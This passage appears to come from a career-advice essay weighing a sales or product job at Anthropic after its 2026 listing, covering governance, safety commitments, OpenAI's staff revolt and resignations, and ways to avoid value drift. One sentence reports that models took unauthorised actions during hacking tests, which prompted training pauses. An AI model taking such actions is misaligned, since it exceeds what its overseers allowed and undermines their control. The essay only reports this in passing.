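In late November Anthropic took the more costly step of pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company but would not slow down further unless the whole industry did. The pause is the best recent evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose sales for safety. It is weaker evidence that the company is slowing AI down, because researchers can keep training and using models that customers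 can't buy, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, gives its opening valuation as $1.5 trillion. New shareholders usually want profit, so a candidate needs to know how much power they have. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus, sets out five classes of shares:

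| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
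| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty lets directors put safety ahead of profit but doesn't specify when they should. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company didn't think this legal freedom was enough, so it created a trust whose members have no financial stake.

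Critics doubted that the Trust had real power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that similarly argued that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

The founders now have more than half the general votes, so outside shareholders can't outvote them on general matters. The founders may also threaten the Trust. Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule it, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. A candidate who worried that Wall Street would take over Anthropic can worry somewhat less, but is relying heavily on the judgement of the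 seven founders. An account executive would also have a small formal role in the company's governance, as one of the employees who hold Class E shares.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says that some people inside the company have this concern. It adds that a catastrophic incident might cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

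Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic would give up profit to avoid the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates both the danger and how much the company would give up for safety. A company selling shares could be expected to do that too, so neither the warnings nor what they leave out is a good guide to what its leaders would do.

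Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better guide. The company refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has fought the designation in court with mixed results, and has told investors that the dispute could make other customers delay or abandon purchases. So its leaders were willing to lose business over a principle. But the principle was about how one customer could use Claude, and stopping work on more powerful models would cost the company far more.

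### Why Carlsmith joined, and whether his reasons apply to sales staff

Carlsmith's post is useful because he accepts most of what critics believe about the danger. He gives a double-digit probability that the technology these companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of these companies to build it. He also thinks everyone who chooses to work at Anthropic should face the serious chance that the company will cause such a disaster or play an important part in it.

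He joined anyway, for three main reasons. He thought he was especially suited to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He expected to learn a lot from seeing frontier development up close. He also judged that Anthropic was good for the world on balance, because it was unusually likely to do valuable things that only frontier companies can do well, such as publishing evidence of dangerous behaviour in its models or supporting regulation from a position of authority. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

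The first reason doesn't apply to an account executive. The second applies in part, since sales staff see how competition and customers' demands affect a company's decisions but see less of the research. The third applies fully, and it matters much more for them than it did for Carlsmith. He said his decision didn't depend on whether Anthropic was good overall, because safety work can be worth doing even at a harmful institution. The decision to take a sales job does depend on that, and Carlsmith was "less sure than I'd like to be that Anthropic is net good".

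Carlsmith was also wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing if that would badly damage its business. He could imagine a time when it ought to drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would. A reader commenting on his post asked what conditions would justify dropping out, and quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who was speaking only for himself. Karnofsky would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. Unclear signs seem most likely, so a candidate can't count on knowing in advance when Anthropic would stop.

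One reader thought Carlsmith had written a full justification for not working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. Others thought he had weighed the arguments differently. The first reader's complaint would be harder to answer if Carlsmith had been joining the sales team, because he would have had all the same doubts without his most specific reason for going.

### Whether a careful competitor makes the race worse

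The most serious objection to Anthropic's case is that even a careful company adds to the competition. Anthropic's rivals have to match its models, and a record share sale shows investors how much money there is in frontier AI. Carlsmith notes that some early investors thought Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier, and that it took costly steps in the past to avoid doing so. It no longer holds back in that way, so its rivals face another strong competitor.

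The best reply comes from Carlsmith, who argues that without Anthropic, the companies at the frontier would be less careful, and governments would hear about the dangers from fewer people who have seen them directly. But he adds that the comparison also depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Its safety researchers might have gone to governments and nonprofits, which would make the loss smaller than it looks, or to OpenAI, which might then be more careful than it is now.

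This reply defends the existence of Anthropic, whereas one candidate can only make it slightly larger. A company worth $1.5 trillion will remain at the frontier with or without another account executive, so the candidate has to ask whether a little more revenue for Anthropic is good. Suppose an extra dollar at a rival does harm *h*, and a dollar at Anthropic is better than a dollar at a rival by *b*. Let *f* be the fraction of Anthropic's extra sales that come at rivals' expense, and *r* the number of extra dollars that rivals raise and spend in response to each extra dollar Anthropic earns. The value of one more dollar in sales is then

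*b* − (1 − *f* + *r*) × *h*.

If 70% of the sales come from rivals and those rivals respond with 20 cents for each dollar, selling Claude does good only if *b* is more than half of *h*. If every customer is new to AI, *b* has to be more than 1.2 times *h*, so Anthropic's growth has to make the world safer outright, not just do less harm than its rivals. People who make the objection believe that *r* is large, and people who make the reply believe that *b* is, but nobody has measured either. The Pentagon dispute and the release pause are decent evidence that *b* is above zero, but they don't show that it is large enough.

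The objection would be stronger if rivals cut their safety testing or raised more money soon after Anthropic released a strong model, or if Anthropic relaxed its safeguards whenever it fell behind. Evidence for the reply would include rivals adopting an expensive safety practice from Anthropic before any law requires it, or Anthropic helping to pass a law that costs it as much as its competitors.

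The release pause is already testing the race to the top. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold back comparable models, that will be much better evidence for it than the frameworks of 2023 and 2024. If they release theirs and Anthropic hurries to catch up, the objection will look stronger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by mid-January. A candidate who can delay answering an offer until then should check whether the framework includes anything Anthropic would do even if its rivals refused to do the same.

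## Judging what staff can change, and when to leave

Someone who has doubts about Anthropic may still hope to improve it from inside. Conscientious employees might make a company more careful day to day by asking awkward questions, and might stop it from doing something reckless in a crisis. They can complain to managers, tell outsiders about wrongdoing or resign. 80,000 Hours thinks that staff can become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a smaller company, but that such efforts often make no difference and sometimes backfire. It advises people to treat influence over a company's culture as a bonus, not as a big reason to take a job.

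80,000 Hours warns that someone who argues badly for caution can convince colleagues that the case for it is weak. Colleagues also listen more to high performers, so it guesses that employees should spend almost all their working time on doing their jobs well. A safety researcher who follows this advice gains influence by doing useful safety work, but an account executive gains it by selling more Claude, which also accelerates AI development.

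As Anthropic grows, new hires matter more as a group but less individually. The company tripled its staff in a year, so at least two-thirds of its employees are recent hires, and they will largely determine its future culture. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz called the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

### The staff revolt at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its board could dismiss him to protect the company's mission. By the end of 20 November, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned two days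 later, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The strongest example of staff power at a frontier AI company comes from OpenAI, where employees used it to restore Sam Altman as chief executive after the board removed him. Because 97% of employees signed the letter demanding his return, many product, sales and operations staff must have taken part. 80,000 Hours adds that Altman seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where the nonprofit's mission would no longer have bound them.

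The signers may have had good reasons. The board had explained itself poorly, and staff could reasonably fear that the company was about to collapse. The crisis also threatened a planned sale that would have let many of them cash in their shares. A candidate who expects colleagues to act as a check on Anthropic should ask which side those colleagues would take if a safety decision threatened the company's survival. At OpenAI only 23 people didn't sign, and one more conscientious salesperson refusing would probably have made little difference.

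### What the 2024 resignations changed

OpenAI's superalignment team had a much better chance of influencing the company than any single employee. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), six people familiar with the team said it never got close to that much, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. One said nobody had defined the promise. The team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the end.

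Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and the team's co-leader, voted to remove Altman, publicly regretted it, and never came back to work after Altman's return. Kahn's sources thought he was the only member of the team with enough political capital to win it computing power. Five of them said the shortage of computing power got worse after the revolt, though another said it had existed from the start. If a team of about 25, backed by a public promise, depended that much on one senior ally, a new account executive shouldn't expect to move resources towards safety.

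Jan Leike, the other co-leader, resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work about future ones. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including the cofounder John Schulman.

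These resignations didn't get the team its chips, but outsiders learned from them how OpenAI had treated a public promise, and 80,000 Hours soon narrowed its OpenAI job listings. Leike didn't urge everyone to leave too. Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he told the remaining staff he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed, and that he was counting on them.

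Publicity brought a quicker result on OpenAI's exit terms. OpenAI had tied shares that departing employees had already earned to an agreement that barred them from even mentioning it existed. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about them. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* describes leaked documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that cast doubt on this. Executives answered questions about the contract at a company meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the exceptions were people whose agreements barred each side from criticising the other.

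Employees pressed for this change from inside, but OpenAI dropped the terms only after Vox made them public. Letting former staff speak is also a much smaller concession than giving up a fifth of the company's computing power. The old terms may have hidden other problems, too. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specific accusations in the open letter about safety that OpenAI insiders published in June 2024, and suggested that the signers' agreements might be the reason.

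The most consequential departure from OpenAI came earlier, in 2021, when seven employees left, partly over differences about safety, and founded Anthropic. Their leaving probably changed the industry far more than staying would have, but it also created another frontier company.

### Leaving or staying at Anthropic in 2026

Before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September 2026, most of the public resignations over safety had been at OpenAI. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation statement, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but believed they had to get there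 first because no one else would act responsibly.

Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with much of this and stayed, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he said the company was "trying its best" and the risk from current models was low, according to AFP's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

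Hubinger and Marks made it harder to dismiss Coxon's warning as the opinion of one unhappy engineer, and they could do that only because they still worked at Anthropic. Their posts suggest that the company lets staff speak quite candidly in public, at least if they lead teams. A new salesperson may not have the same freedom. Even Carlsmith, who spoke only for himself, showed his post about joining Anthropic to its communications staff before he published it.

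Employees have also acted together. In July, more than 1,300 staff at frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models during hacking tests. This is the best evidence that insiders can push companies towards caution. Account executives can sign such letters as easily as researchers. But the incidents alone were a reason to pause, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model.

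Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before he published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), and he was about to join METR. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and doubts that politicians will restrain the companies while the public can't see what happens inside them. METR's November finding about Anthropic's acceleration shows that outsiders can learn some of what happens inside a company.

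In October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called on people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio, 2026). He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, because insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. Bengio has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wants people from the frontier companies to join efforts like it.

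Benton reports that safety researchers who stay usually say less conscientious people would replace them if they left. That is a serious reply to Bengio, since a careless safety researcher could miss a danger that a careful one would catch, but it is a weak reason for an account executive to stay. On the earlier estimates, leaving a sales job would also slow Anthropic down by only minutes or hours a year. A salesperson who has lost confidence in the company therefore gives up little influence by leaving, but is also unlikely to change much by doing so.

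### How far these cases apply to product and sales staff

Nearly all the people who resigned or spoke out by name were researchers or safety staff. The nearest to an exception is Shaya Zarkesh, though his work was still much closer to the models than an account executive's. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training Claude to use computers, later led a team that built internal research infrastructure, and left in about August 2026.

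The cases therefore provide little evidence about a salesperson's influence. Commercial staff see things that researchers may not, such as a promise to a customer that the safeguards can't support, or pressure to loosen a rule for a large contract. A salesperson can object, and a product manager can delay a feature or choose a safer default setting. These actions can prevent harm to users, but they have much less effect on whether the company trains a more dangerous model next year.

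A salesperson's resignation would probably attract less attention too. Antonin (2026) stresses in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Coxon was an ordinary engineer and that his announcement still drew more than 115 million views. But Coxon had helped train the models he was warning about, and colleagues who led safety teams backed him up.

### Golden handcuffs and value drift

Golden handcuffs are pay, especially company shares, that makes it costly to leave. Employers usually hand over shares in stages, a process called vesting. Suppose an offer includes $400,000 of shares over four years, with the first $100,000 vesting after twelve months. Someone who resigns after ten months gives up the full $400,000, including $100,000 that was two months away. If the share price doubles, so does the loss, so leaving costs more when the company is doing well. Antonin notes that Coxon left two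 months before his first shares vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of speaking for money.

Anthropic's stock-market listing makes it easier for employees to turn vested shares into savings once they are free to sell, but they still lose their unvested shares if they leave.

Value drift is a gradual change in a person's beliefs or aims, caused by surroundings and incentives rather than good arguments. 80,000 Hours thinks employees of the leading companies are unlikely to reverse their views completely, because their colleagues are at least somewhat worried about AI. It is more concerned that someone who joins thinking the company takes the risks too lightly will slowly start to do the same.

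In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains how this can happen to people with good motives. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and compromising on safety to stay there becomes easier to justify. He thinks this helps explain how Anthropic went from doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all to believing it should advance the frontier. He was surprised by how much his own view shifted after he left.

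That shift is only moderate evidence that Anthropic had distorted his judgement. He already had doubts when he resigned, and he then had hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media. A new social circle can change someone's mind for bad reasons as well as good ones. People can also drift for reasons other than money. Bengio says he played down warnings about AI for years because he needed to believe he could keep doing the work he loved.

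### Checks to set before accepting

80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends and savings outside the company, acting if the job changes, and staying ready to quit. These are easy to agree with and easy to put off, so a candidate should turn them into specific commitments before the first payday:

| Check | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Set aside a year's living costs, counting no unvested shares | Live on a salary that another employer would pay, and sell some shares when allowed |
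| Outside friends | Choose two people who know about AI risk and have no stake in the company | Talk to them regularly about the work, as far as confidentiality allows |
| Conditions for leaving | Write them down and give both friends a copy | Tell the friends when a condition is met, even if it now seems unimportant |
| Review date | Put the first review six months after the start date | Decide again whether to accept the job, as if it were a new offer |
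| Change of job | List the kinds of work to refuse | Ask to move back, and leave if the answer is no |

The written conditions for leaving matter most, and they should be specific enough to check. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute to the superalignment team was hard to enforce because there was no agreed way to count it. "Leave if Anthropic stops caring about safety" would be hard to apply too, because there will always be some evidence that it still cares. It would be better to commit to leaving if Anthropic releases a new frontier model without publishing a report on its risks within 30 days, if it threatens to take away a critic's shares, or if it ends its pause on general releases without explaining which safety measures it has completed.

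Each condition needs a response and a deadline, such as raising the matter with a manager within a week and resigning within three months if nothing changes. The employee can still decide that a condition was a mistake, but they should have to explain to both friends what they have learned since writing it, and "everyone here thinks it's fine" shouldn't count as an explanation.

After the first year, a good time for staff to review whether to stay is just after a batch of shares vests, when the next payment is furthest away. The review should cover their own work as well as the company, since a product manager hired to improve a billing page may by then be improving Claude's ability to do AI research.

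### Other places to work

Leaving a job at an AI company, or turning one down, is easier with somewhere else to go. Coefficient Giving is looking for people to start AI safety nonprofits, and it is short of founders rather than money. Max Nadeau, who works on its technical safety team, described the programme on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder is Coefficient Giving. Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million without preliminary results, and teams with early results can seek $2 million to $20 million. The organisations Nadeau most wants include ones that independently check AI companies' safety claims and ones that build shared infrastructure for the field.

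Some of this work suits people from product and sales better than they might expect. Research reduces risk only if someone uses it, and persuading a company or a government to adopt a safeguard is a lot like selling. A product manager may also be better than a researcher at finding out what those companies and governments need. But Nadeau wants founders who can explain convincingly how their work would reduce catastrophic risk, and many commercial candidates would need a technical partner to do that. The pay is also less certain. The smallest grant would cover less than eight months of the $305,000 minimum salary that Anthropic advertised for its safeguards product manager.

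Grantmaking, or deciding which projects a funder should support, is another possibility. 80,000 Hours thinks a shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new money for years. Experience as a manager, recruiter or investor helps, but these jobs are hard to get without knowing the field, and grantmaking experience may not count for much outside AI safety. People who don't want to found anything can look for product or operations jobs at existing organisations such as METR and LawZero. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

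For most account executives, the easiest move is to a company that sells AI products without building frontier models, but that job would probably do little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Someone with a realistic chance of a safety nonprofit job should usually apply for that first, before Anthropic's offer expires.
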